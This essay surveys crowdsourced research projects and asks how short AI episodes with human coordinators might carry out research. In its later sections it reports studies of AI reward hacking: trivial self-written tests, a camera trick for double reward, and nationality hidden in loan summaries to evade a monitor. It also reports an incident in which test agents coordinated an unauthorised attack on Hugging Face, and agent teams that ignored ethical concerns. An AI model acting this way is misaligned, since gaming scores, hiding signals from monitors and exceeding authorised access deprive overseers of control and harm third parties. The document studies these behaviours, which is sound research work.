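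If Alice makes four piles of 25, 24, 27 and 26 coins, Bob can take only two of them. His best choice is the last two, which give him 53 of the 102 coins, just over half. Contributors worked out some small cases and conjectured that with k² piles Bob can always get at least 1/k of the coins. Boris Alexeev gave this conjecture to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, which produced a proof in Lean. Within days, another participant had found a human-readable proof, Tao had used AlphaEvolve to look for the answer with other numbers of piles, and someone else had noticed a connection with a recent paper on packing squares, which supplied the rest of the answer.

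No participant had to do much, and the AI system's part was a single well-defined run. But as in Polymath, someone had to make the question precise, and others had to recognise that the answer was connected to something they had read. Tao then wrote up the story with a complete proof.

Tao set up a public wiki page that lists such contributions by type. It separates problems that an AI system solved alone, problems that AI and people solved together, and cases in which AI found an existing solution or translated a known proof into Lean. It also marks whether each result is complete, partial or wrong. An entry can change category when somebody finds an older paper. The page warns against using it as a league table, because the problems differ greatly in difficulty and people rarely report failed attempts.

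Reporting only successes can badly distort how capable a system appears. A system that solves 1% of the problems it tries will solve about ten in a thousand attempts. If its developers announce only those ten, readers can't distinguish it from a system that solved ten out of ten. Tao also discussed this selection bias in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Tao has become more positive about AI tools. In September 2024 he said that an OpenAI model was like "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". *Terence Tao* (Nicholson, 2026), published on OpenAI's website, reports that in March 2026 he called current models ready for prime time in mathematics and theoretical physics. According to Daily Maverick (2026), he uses AI to search the literature, write code, run calculations and try out "crazier things" that would once have taken days.

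In 2024, Tao proposed a plan for large collaborations. As Hartnett describes it, mathematicians would choose a problem that breaks into thousands of parts, AI would solve many of the easiest ones in a form Lean can check, and people would take the hardest. This would be like Polymath without the need for moderators to check contributions, but it applies only to problems that can be divided in advance, and Gowers had tried to avoid that division. In the interview with Patel, Tao said he thought that AI makes papers richer and broader but not deeper, and that combinations of people and AI will dominate mathematics for much longer than some expect.

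Opinions on how good AI models are at mathematics go out of date quickly. In May 2026, after trying ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, Gowers wrote on his blog that mathematicians keep having to revise their estimates of these models upwards. In August he wrote another post, on what kinds of mathematics the models are good at, a few days after OpenAI claimed to have solved ten major problems. He explained the timing for readers a month later, which he called "the distant future".

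## What the long-term coordinators did

Suppose an ecologist wants the public to count penguins in half a million photographs from automatic cameras. She might spend three years on the project, while a volunteer might spend ten minutes. First she has to choose a question that can be split into small tasks, such as how many penguins are in each picture. Then she builds a website where people click on every bird, writes the instructions, and finds and briefs volunteers. As the clicks come in, she judges which to trust. After a few weeks she may find that volunteers mistake chicks for rocks, and add pictures of chicks to the tutorial. Finally, she combines the counts into a population estimate and writes a paper.

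Most projects built from short contributions involve these eight jobs in some form. Five of the projects described so far shared them out as follows:

| Job | Galaxy Zoo | Foldit | Equational Theories Project | First Polymath project | Ought's relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Astronomers with a survey to sort | Scientists, who picked the proteins | Tao and the other organisers | Gowers | Ought, which took puzzles from Project Euler |
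| Building the instrument or score | Astronomers, who made the six buttons | Scientists, who supplied the energy function and tools | Participants, who built websites and checks around Lean | Gowers, with ground rules instead of a score | Ought, which set up the notes and code editor |
| Writing tasks | Astronomers, once for all the images | Scientists, one puzzle at a time | Maintainers, from discussions in the chat | Participants, who chose what to comment on | Each player, for the next one |
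| Recruiting and briefing | Astronomers, with a tutorial and a short test | The game's makers, through a public website | Maintainers, who helped newcomers in the chat | Gowers and Tao, through their blogs | Ought, with notes from earlier players |
| Judging | A weighted vote, which astronomers compared with expert catalogues | The score, followed by X-ray data or laboratory tests | Lean, with people to check the definitions | Other participants and the moderators | Project Euler's website |
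| Changing the plan | Astronomers, who corrected for shared errors | Scientists, who added rules and repaired the score | Maintainers and contributors in the chat | Gowers and Tao, with summaries and new threads | Whoever had the current turn |
| Joining the results | A program that combined the votes | Scientists, who refined the best models | A program that collected the theorems | Gowers and Tao, then a group on a wiki | The next player |
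| Writing up | Astronomers | Scientists, with groups of players as co-authors | People who claimed sections of the paper | A group of participants | Ought's staff |

The organisers chose the question in all five projects. Software did most of the work of combining contributions in Galaxy Zoo and the Equational Theories Project, because the contributions arrived in a fixed format. Only the relay left changes of plan entirely to short-term contributors. They solved few of the problems, though the relay also allowed little time for each one.

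The jobs also differ in how long they last. Galaxy Zoo's astronomers used one task for every image, so they could finish writing it before the first volunteer arrived. The maintainers of the Equational Theories Project had to keep writing new tasks as the easy questions ran out.

### Volunteers who came back

Many people who made short contributions stayed with a project for months. Sauermann and Franzoni (2015), in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, followed 100,386 participants in seven Zooniverse projects over each project's first 180 days. The tasks included coding images and transcribing ships' logbooks. The volunteers gave a total of 129,540 hours, worth about $1.55 million at the $12 an hour that American student research assistants typically earned.

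On average across the seven projects, the most active 10% of volunteers made 79% of the classifications, with a range of 71% to 88%. About 73% of volunteers never came back after their first day, and they made 15% of the classifications. The average returning volunteer therefore made roughly 15 times as many classifications as the average volunteer who didn't return.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone contributes the same amount and close to 1 if one person does nearly everything. The seven projects averaged 0.85. Sauermann and Franzoni cite figures of 0.75 to 0.79 for open-source software and at least 0.92 for Wikipedia.

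Volunteers spent an average of 7 to 26 minutes on each day they took part, depending on the project. Even people who were active on at least seven days waited about five days before their second visit and more than eight days between their sixth and seventh. But unlike a series of different people, a typical regular remembered the task from one visit to the next.

That memory seems to have made only a modest difference to their speed. In six of the seven projects the most active volunteers were faster than the others, and on average they needed 14% less time per classification. They were generally no faster on their first day, which suggests that they learned with practice. Most of their extra output came from working more hours. Enough newcomers could have replaced the regulars with little loss of speed. The study did not compare accuracy, so the regulars may have been better in ways it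 did not measure.

In Foldit, a practised player was probably much harder to replace. Sauermann and Franzoni note that a very small number of players made most of the improvements in score. Few players managed the strand-swapping puzzle, for example.

Volunteers who leave also create work for the coordinators. In the Zooniverse projects, daily activity was highest soon after launch and then declined, because newcomers did not make up for the people who stopped. It rose again briefly after emails to volunteers or press coverage, such as a *Time* magazine article about Planet Hunters in April 2011. Sauermann and Franzoni conclude that organisers have to keep recruiting throughout a project and look for ways to bring back former volunteers, which may take considerable time and money.

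Coordinators also have to decide how much to ask of each volunteer. Barbosu and Gans (2017), in *Storm Crowds*, studied a format change on Zooniverse that made contributions less divisible, so that each piece was larger. Afterwards, the average volunteer made fewer contributions in total. But anonymous volunteers completed more contributions than before, and these were of high quality, while registered volunteers completed about as many. The total value of the completed contributions rose.

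### Letting the crowd make the plan

Most regular contributors to citizen science repeated a task that someone else had designed, and did not coordinate the work. Short contributions can replace the coordinator too only if contributors can also do the planning.

Turkomatic, a system by Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012), gave that job to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They broke a task into simpler steps, and kept breaking those down until each was short enough to do. Other workers then did the steps and combined the results. The requester could watch the plan develop and change it at any point. Crowds that planned without supervision were only partly successful, and the results were substantially better when the requester stepped in.

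*Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) cites Turkomatic as a case in which a crowd's changes to its own plan were inconsistent or illogical and fell short of what the requester wanted. The paper attributes this to workers not always having the context they need for planning. Someone asked to plan one part of a travel guide, for example, may not know whether it is for students or retired people, and may divide the work sensibly but for the wrong reader. In CrowdForge, similarly, one bad outline spoiled much of the work that followed.

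Mistakes can also spread when the researchers have designed all the steps themselves. In *Dropping the Baton* (2019), 325 crowd workers tried to solve a fictional terrorist plot through a fixed series of tasks. The study reports that their performance depended on the amount and quality of the material they received. Each step supplied material for the next, so an early mistake could affect later work. The researchers speculate that a second process could run in the opposite direction and refine the crowd's analysis from the top down. Such a process would need a person or a program with a view of the whole case.

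### An article that no worker saw as a whole

Carnegie Mellon's Knowledge Accelerator is the best evidence that a crowd can work without such a person. *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016) argues that systems from Wikipedia to teams of hired experts depend on a few people who keep the big picture in mind, and that these people become a bottleneck. Aniket Kittur, who had also worked on CrowdForge and the study of Polymath, pointed out that Wikipedia was losing core editors faster than it could replace them.

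According to *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016), the Knowledge Accelerator had people on Mechanical Turk gather information about a question, and a program called Alloy used machine learning to sort their findings into categories. The system issued new assignments based on those findings and built the article's outline from them as it went. Its outline depended much less on one person's guess than CrowdForge's, which workers had to write before anyone collected facts.

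The team tried the system on 11 questions, including how to unclog a bathroom drain, how to fix a PlayStation 3 that shows a solid yellow light, and which day trips from Barcelona are best. Paid reviewers compared each article with other web pages, including the top five Google results, and rated the crowd's articles significantly higher in almost all cases. According to Campus Technology's *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (2016), the two exceptions were both travel questions. The researchers suggested this was because travel websites already put a lot of effort into collecting good advice.

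An article cost about $100, roughly thirty times as much as one of CrowdForge's articles about New York. The comparison is rough because the newer articles had to answer a particular question. Kittur thought the cost might be much lower if the system could present its results as a list instead of a coherent article, so much of the money probably went toward joining the pieces.

The reviewers also came from Mechanical Turk, and they may not have noticed a wrong instruction for repairing a games console. The questions also required no new knowledge, since workers could find the answers on the web. Within these limits, though, the result is evidence against the view that someone must always keep the whole project in mind. The researchers designed the process once and reused it for drains, consoles and day trips, without an editor who understood each subject.

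The coordinators still chose the questions, designed the stages and wrote the software. The system could choose the headings for an article about drains, but it could not determine that readers needed a video instead, or that the question was a poor one.

### Crowds with managers

A different group, based mainly at Stanford, gave crowds managers instead. In its earlier flash teams, a requester could hire experts such as designers and programmers online for a fixed sequence of linked tasks. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* reports that these teams designed prototypes, developed courses and made animated films in half the working time of traditional self-managed teams. But when Valentine and colleagues tried this approach on more open-ended goals, it kept failing because nobody could list all the necessary tasks in advance.

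They therefore built flash organisations, which have roles and a hierarchy, as a company does. When a leader created a role, such as interface designer, software called Foundry offered it to experts who had already passed a skills test. Filling a role took a median of 14 minutes. Any worker could copy the current plan, edit it and submit the changes to the person one level up, who accepted or rejected them. Contributors to the Equational Theories Project proposed changes to shared code in much the same way, but workers in flash organisations proposed changes to the organisation's own plan.

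Valentine and colleagues gave three leaders from outside the research team a budget and six weeks. The leaders' organisations had 93 workers in all, who completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours.

| Leader | Product | Cost | Changes to the plan | From the leader | From team leads | From other workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A medical student | A tablet app and website for reporting injuries from an ambulance | $46,191 | 335 | 7% | 93% | 0% |
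| A team of card-game makers | A storytelling card game with an app | $6,650 | 113 | 21% | 48% | 31% |
| A member of a consulting firm's technology lab | A website for planning client workshops | $36,604 | 118 | 67% | 18% | 15% |

All three organisations finished on time and satisfied their leaders. Independent experts judged that each product met its goal and was at least average for a project of that kind.

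Many changes responded to things nobody could have known at the start. The medical student showed a prototype to users, who found that it did not suit the most serious injuries. He sketched a new design, and the team leads turned it into 15 more tasks. Partway through, he also realised that the app might have to comply with American rules on the privacy of medical records. The marketplace had no expert on these rules, so he hired a web security engineer in Egypt, who taught himself the rules and got help from a university compliance officer.

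The card-game makers hired twelve poets to write short poems for the cards, then noticed that the poems lacked a common tone. They created a role for another poet, who reviewed all the poems and made them consistent. Soylent's crowd had a similar problem when separate cuts to a paragraph clashed, but its fixed stages included nobody who could notice and fix this. At the consulting firm, the leader of the programming team struggled to make a plan, so the project's leader gave the role to another member of that team.

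Of all 566 changes, 68% came from team leads, 22% from the leaders and 9% from other workers. (The paper's text swaps the last two shares, as its figures for each organisation show.) Much of the planning therefore passed from the person who wanted the product to people hired from a crowd. In the ambulance project, the first Android developer the student hired became the leader in practice, and the student proposed only 7% of the changes himself.

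But the workers stayed longer than the players in Ought's relay. On average, each worked about 35 hours and completed seven tasks, and half of the tasks took more than three hours. Foundry could have hired a new person for every task, but the leaders preferred to rehire people who already knew the project. Several people could share the coordinator's job, and most of them stayed long enough to understand part of the project well.

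Some workers complained that the constant changes came at the expense of careful planning by the leaders. Valentine and colleagues claimed only that such organisations could achieve complex goals. The study had no comparison group, so it did not test whether an ordinary team would have made the same products better or more cheaply.

### Whether a fixed plan can be enough

*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) generalizes from this experience to argue that fixed workflows constrain complex work. To write a workflow, a coordinator has to know in advance what the workers will need to do, but in design and engineering people often find that out only by doing some of the work. The medical student could not have written tasks for the redesign before the users had tried the prototype.

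Retelny's doctoral thesis, *Expert crowdsourcing with flash teams and organizations*, adds that such goals require deep knowledge of the subject, so they do not break down into independent tasks that anyone could do. In slides from the same period, Bernstein (2017) quotes the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who wrote in 2002 that this sort of collaboration is limited by how modular the project is, how small its pieces are, and how much work it takes to combine them, rather than by the project's total cost or complexity. By this standard, Galaxy Zoo could grow almost without limit, because each click was tiny, separate and easy to add up. Polymath had far fewer contributions and still reached a point where people could not keep up.

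The argument is strongest against plans that stay fixed. The Knowledge Accelerator also used small tasks, but it revised its assignments as information came in. Similarly, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found in their survey of workflows for crowds and language models that designers who wanted creative results could use a structure that adapted during the work, or let a user guide it. A workflow can therefore leave some decisions open, as long as its designer knows which ones will need changing.

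The remaining disagreement is about how much the plan can change without a person who understands the goal. The Knowledge Accelerator's software rearranged the contents of an article, but the result was always an article. The flash organisations' leaders could change the goal. With a week left, the card-game makers decided to add a mobile app, which needed a new team with different skills. The consulting firm's project ran short of time and money, so its leader and teams settled for a less ambitious website. Software could in principle make such choices, but it would have to judge which parts of the product mattered most to the people who wanted it.

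### AI agents in charge of a research project

AI agents can already do some of the coordinator's jobs. In Anthropic's programming harness, the first session wrote the task list for all the later ones. The engineers had asked for a familiar kind of program, so the model could write most of the list from its knowledge of similar ones, whereas nobody has such a list for open-ended research.

Researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested agents on research of this sort in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They explain that existing tests either use narrow tasks with easily checked answers or submit AI-written papers to anonymous peer review. They consider peer review a poor measure because reviewers are overstretched, their decisions vary a good deal by chance, and many reviews are of low quality.

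They instead ran what they call shadow evaluations. An agent receives the central question of a strong, unpublished research paper, so it cannot look up the answer. It tries to answer the question itself, and the paper's authors grade the result. The researchers did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, and gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

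The agents completed all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress towards answering the questions. People had already done one of the hardest coordinating jobs by supplying questthat experts had found worth months of work. The agents still had to decide what to try, recognise when an approach was failing and work out what their results meant. They did well on tasks they could check by running a program, but badly on those that required judging whether the research was making progress.

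Two papers are a small sample, and the researchers describe their findings as early evidence. The graders may also have been too strict with answers that differed from their own, although they were better placed than an anonymous reviewer to recognise a good answer. Lack of running time probably does not explain the failure by itself, because the agents could run many experiments in six days. They might have got further if a researcher had redirected them every day, as the medical student redirected his programmers after the user tests.

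## What carries over to research done by short AI episodes

Those agents ran for six days at a time. A project that kept its AI assistants to short episodes would look more like Ought's relay or the Equational Theories Project, with many small runs and a person in charge. But AI episodes differ from human contributors, so the human results are too optimistic a guide in some respects and too pessimistic in others.

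### Thinking between contributions

A comment in the first Polymath project might have taken ten minutes to write, but its author had usually spent years learning mathematics and may have been thinking about the problem on the way to work. Suppose the six people who did most of the work each spent two hours a day on it for 37 days. That is 444 hours, while writing all 800 comments at ten minutes each would take about 133. The two hours a day is a guess, but the example shows how a count of comments can miss most of the work.

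A model also brings a kind of training to each episode, since it has learned from more text than anyone could read. But it can't think about a problem between episodes, as a person might on the walk to work.

Polymath therefore probably overstates what short episodes could do on a problem where understanding builds up slowly. Tao, for instance, still knew Polymath5 well enough to use the remark that revived it. An episode could read all of the project's public discussion, but only if someone thought to supply it along with the right new papers.

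Ought's relay is a closer match, but its low success rate understates what a chain of AI episodes would manage, because a current model reads far faster than the players did and knows a great deal of programming.

### A crowd of copies

Human crowds are varied, and people tend to choose work that suits them. Nobody assigned Jason Dyer his coin puzzle in Polymath, for example. Copies of one model have the same knowledge, and they work on whatever the coordinator gives them.

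Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured how much this matters. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The copies worked separately but could share code and post findings to a forum.

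In one version of the experiment, the nine copies started without any particular direction and soon crowded into a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. In the other version, each copy had its own starting point. Anthropic's examples include trying tools for examining the inside of a model and thinking about giving some training data more weight. These hints were deliberately vague, but the copies that had them improved faster and reached a higher final score.

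Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into eleven families and measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which is zero when all the ideas fall in one family and grows as they spread more evenly across families. If nine copies pursue nine different families, the entropy is about 3.2 bits. If seven pursue the same family and the other two each pursue a different one, it is about 1 bit.

The researchers also asked Claude for a large pool of specific ideas before the work began. This pool was lopsided too, and more rounds of sampling and debate reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Many ideas that sounded sensible also failed in practice. So the coordinator has to supply the variety that a human crowd would bring on its own. Nine vague sentences may be enough, but someone has to know the subject well enough to write them.

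A project could get some variety by using several different models, but it would also need to make good use of the best one. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* tests whether self-organising teams of language models can at least match their strongest member. The organisational research it draws on found that human teams can, but the model teams fell short. A coordinator would probably do better to assign each task to a model than to leave the models to discuss it.

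AI copies also have the advantage that a coordinator can start another run without waiting for the right volunteer, whereas Zooniverse's organisers had to keep recruiting. Nor do copies leave a task undone because it is dull.

### Cheap attempts and exact repeats

The nine copies worked for a total of 800 hours over five days and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the computing for their experiments, which shows that a lot of attempts can be affordable. Their best method scored 0.97. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The comparison does not show what score a determined human team could have reached, because the two researchers had far fewer hours and were adjusting known methods.

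The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another strong one worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas in Anthropic's own production system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave similar agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, and the best methods reduced them significantly. Public benchmarks already measured such failures, including deception and flattery of the user. Quick attempts are most useful where such a score exists, as in Foldit.

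They also make flaws in the score more harmful. Each test question in the first study had two possible answers, and the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. The agents found that they could learn the right answer to a question by changing only that prediction and seeing whether the score went up. None of the researchers had expected this. Only very strict limits, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours, prevented such tricks.

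These nine agents ran for nearly 90 hours each, so their results don't show that short episodes would have done as well. In early trials, agents given a fixed sequence of steps (propose ideas, plan, write code, test it, train, analyse) did worse than agents given no sequence. Wen and colleagues think the sequence pushed agents into full training runs when they should have run a small experiment first. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein had made the same complaint about fixed workflows for people. A chain of short episodes can avoid some of this problem if the coordinator chooses each task after seeing the previous result.

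Fast reading favours AI episodes, since newcomers to Polymath and late players in the relay lost so much time to reading. Long inputs still make models less reliable, but the nine copies did best when the whole collection of findings was stored on their own machines, and less well when they had to search a remote database. Browsing let them come across findings they would not have known to look for.

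A coordinator can also restart an episode from exactly the same input. A person can't read a puzzle for the first time twice, so whenever the relay failed, Ought couldn't tell whether the notes or the player had caused the failure. With episodes, the coordinator could give one handover note to 20 fresh runs. If 18 of them complete the next step, the note is good enough. If only five do, she can rewrite it and try 20 more. Model output is partly random even with identical input, so she needs several runs to see the effect of a change.

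Repetition can also mislead. Some of the nine copies trained a model many times with different random starting values, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next model, so part of their apparent progress was luck.

### The case that a chain stays short-sighted

A research project that takes months has a distant goal, even if each episode is short. In Carlsmith's picture, only the person in charge holds that goal, and the AI in each episode aims at a good score for its own output. If so, the AI has no reason in any episode to gather power for later.

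A team at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose the action with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. Their method sets γ to 0, which leaves only r₁, and adds an approval term, an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how the step turns out. In a chain of research episodes, each episode could be one step.

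In their first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for covering the difficult cases. Suppose a thorough set of tests and a trivial set both earn 0.9, and the program passes 60% of the thorough tests or 100% of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the reward for the tests to the reward for passing them, which favours the trivial tests by 1.9 to 1.5. Training that scores each step alone gives both sets 0.9, so it doesn't favour the trivial ones.

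The real results followed this pattern. Models with ordinary training learned to write trivial tests. They earned more reward than models trained with Farquhar and colleagues' method, but their programs did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back.

In a third experiment, a system was supposed to push one box into a hole in a simple simulated grid. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. By pushing one box in front of the camera, the system could get both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. It did this when its training looked many steps ahead, but not when the training looked only one step ahead. When approval was noisier, the training had to look further ahead before the system could do the task at all. Even then, the researchers could find a number of steps that produced good work without the cheating. Worse oversight therefore leaves less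 room to keep a system short-sighted.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. The proof covers only the incentives that training creates, and they point out that a model may seek such control for other reasons, such as the character its developers gave it. The system also still has an incentive to win approval for the current step, possibly by misleading the overseer. They recommend making each step the largest piece of work that the overseer can judge accurately.

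Short-sighted training will probably reduce performance somewhat. Top players of the board game Go thought AlphaGo's "Move 37" was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. A system with short-sighted training would struggle to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Because the method reduces performance, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, whose mistakes people can mostly still detect. They developed it for much stronger systems.

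### How the shared record can defeat it

Carlsmith's argument and the DeepMind experiments concern how developers train a model, so a project gets little of the benefit if it takes a model trained on week-long tasks and runs it for an hour at a time. Even with the right training, developers could undo the benefit by rewarding an episode for a handover note according to how well the next episode does with it. This would be a natural way to score notes, but when Farquhar and colleagues did something very similar in a second version of another experiment, about loans, the cheating came back.

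In the original loan experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Models with ordinary training rarely triggered the monitor, but their decisions still depended on nationality. One applicant, a Welsh teacher, earned $355 a year more than she spent, and the model praised her finances in the rewritten text. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the model called the same margin extremely low.

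When each step was scored alone, the model stopped putting the nationality into the tone of its summaries. In the second version, a fixed copy of the model decided on the loan, and the score for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The model learned to do this again.

This matters for any project that relies on people reading the shared record. A plan in a shared record is easier to inspect than one inside a single long run, because it is written down. But a coordinator who read those summaries would have seen ordinary remarks about income and debt. The rerun test is still a good way for a coordinator to improve her own notes, but using it to train episodes would reward anything in a note that helps later runs score well, including hints she can't detect.

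The record can also come to contain a plan that no single episode would have made. One episode writes down a list of next steps, and the next gets a good score for carrying out the first of them. Carlsmith discusses a remark by Yudkowsky that an AI system that only makes plans is one short computer command away from being dangerous, because a simple program could carry out each plan and ask for the next. A chain of episodes with a shared record works roughly like that program. Carlsmith replies that the wrong command can make many useful things dangerous, and that this is a different problem from a system with dangerous goals of its own. His distinction seems right, but the coordinator is still responsible for what the whole chain does.

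Other critics doubt that short-sighted training produces short-sighted models. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that a model might learn to do its own optimising over the text in its context. A long project record would give it plenty of such text. A model could also learn a goal close to the intended one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers models that seek high reward on the current episode, models that seek reinforcement for each individual action, and models that want developers to deploy them. The last kind would care about what happens after its episode ends, because its output affects whether it runs again.

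An incident in July 2026 shows how far a plan can spread between separate runs. While OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, for several days. They coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test scored them. The investigators also saw agents risk failing their own task so that others could learn something, which an agent interested only in its own score would have no reason to do.

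The incident is evidence that running agents separately isn't enough to confine a plan to one run, since agents with access to any common storage may turn it into a shared record. But the agents involved were not short-sighted research assistants, and the incident doesn't show how a model with DeepMind's kind of training would behave.

Groups of agents can also go wrong without planning to. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated how opinions spread among agents and found that agents that behaved well individually could settle into a stable bad consensus because they conformed to one another. Episodes that read the conclusions of earlier episodes are exposed to the same pressure, although nobody seems to have tested this in a research project.

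Dividing the work can itself cause harm. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this in 12 simulated business tasks, described in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. In ten of the tasks, teams of agents acted as consultants to a client that could earn more by harming people. Asked how a bank could earn more from consumer loans, a single Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers because it judged this predatory. It scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of copies of the same model proposed finding customers in poor areas and refinancing their loans automatically, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

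In these teams, agents with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, focused on those jobs, and some ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns. In the software tasks, agents solved separate subproblems and none kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system. The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested for safety in this kind of work, so better models may reduce the problem.

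Something similar could happen in research without anyone intending it. An episode asked to raise a model's benchmark score may find a method that also makes the model harder to monitor. Unless the briefing mentions monitoring, neither that episode nor the one that checks the score has a reason to report this. The coordinator, or a separate check of the whole project, would have to look for such side effects.

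### A project of 85 episodes

Suppose a researcher wants a chatbot to stop agreeing with users who are wrong. She has twelve possible interventions, such as changing the training data or adding an instruction, and wants to try each three times to see how much the results vary by chance. She divides the work like this:

- 36 episodes each run one experiment (12 interventions × 3 repeats).
- 36 episodes each check one of those runs.
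- 12 episodes each summarise the three runs of one intervention.
- 1 episode writes the report.

That makes 85 episodes. If she reads only the twelve summaries and the report, at ten minutes each, she spends 130 minutes. Reading all 36 runs would take 360 minutes, so she saves 230 minutes, or 64%.

This calculation assumes that one set of instructions works for every run, that a run takes ten minutes to read, and that the summaries are accurate. It leaves out the time she spends writing the instructions, which is the same either way. She can test the summaries by opening six runs at random, which takes another hour but still saves her a lot of time overall. If six of the 36 runs contained serious mistakes that the checks had missed, she would have about a 70% chance of opening at least one of them. The checks may miss mistakes that are common in the runs, particularly if the same model does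 both.

Now suppose that each experiment builds on the last. She tries one change, looks at the result and decides what to try next. The project still has 85 episodes, but she has to make a decision after each of the first eleven experiments. If the summary gives her everything she needs for the decision, she still reads for only 130 minutes. If not, she has to open some of the runs:

| Runs she opens after each of the first eleven experiments | Total reading time | Compared with reading all 36 runs |
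|---|---|---|
| None | 130 minutes | 230 minutes less |
| One | 240 minutes | 120 minutes less |
| Two | 350 minutes | 10 minutes less |
| All three | 460 minutes | 100 minutes more |

The summaries save her almost no reading if she opens two runs per experiment, and they add to it if she opens all three. In both versions, the table leaves out the time she needs to think about each decision.

How often she would have to open a run depends on what the next step requires. If she is tuning a single setting, she needs only the best value so far, which a summary can give her. A summary may not be enough when an experiment fails for an unknown reason. Wen and colleagues describe a case in which a promising idea scores badly because the training became numerically unstable. If the summary reports the score but leaves out the instability, she might drop a good idea, whereas reading the training log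 would let her fix a setting and run it again.

The dependent project also takes longer to finish. Suppose a run takes an hour, a check 15 minutes, and a summary or the report 5 minutes. In the independent project, all the runs can happen at once, then all the checks and so on, and the researcher has read everything after about three and a half hours. In the dependent project, the twelve experiments run one after another, and she has to read each summary before the next experiment can start. This takes more than 18 hours, and she has to be available eleven times during that period.

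Mistakes also spread further in the dependent project. If each summary has a 5% chance of being seriously wrong, the independent project ends with an average of 11.4 sound results out of twelve. In the dependent project, every experiment after the first wrong summary rests on a mistake, so only about 8.7 are sound on average. The chance that at least one of the twelve summaries is seriously wrong is 46%.

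She could avoid most of the reading by letting an episode choose each next experiment. The agents in the shadow evaluations did this badly, though the nine copies that had a clear score to aim at did it well. She would also lose part of the safety argument, because the project's direction would then come from the record instead of from her.

As a compromise, an episode could read the three runs after each experiment and propose a few next steps on half a page, with reasons. She picks one before anyone knows how it will turn out. If this takes her five minutes each time, it adds 55 minutes and brings her total to 185, about half the time she would need to read every run. Her choice is the kind of approval that Farquhar and colleagues recommend, and she keeps control of where the project goes. But she has to be able to recognise a good next step from half a page, and the episode that wrote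 it has an incentive to make its proposals look good.
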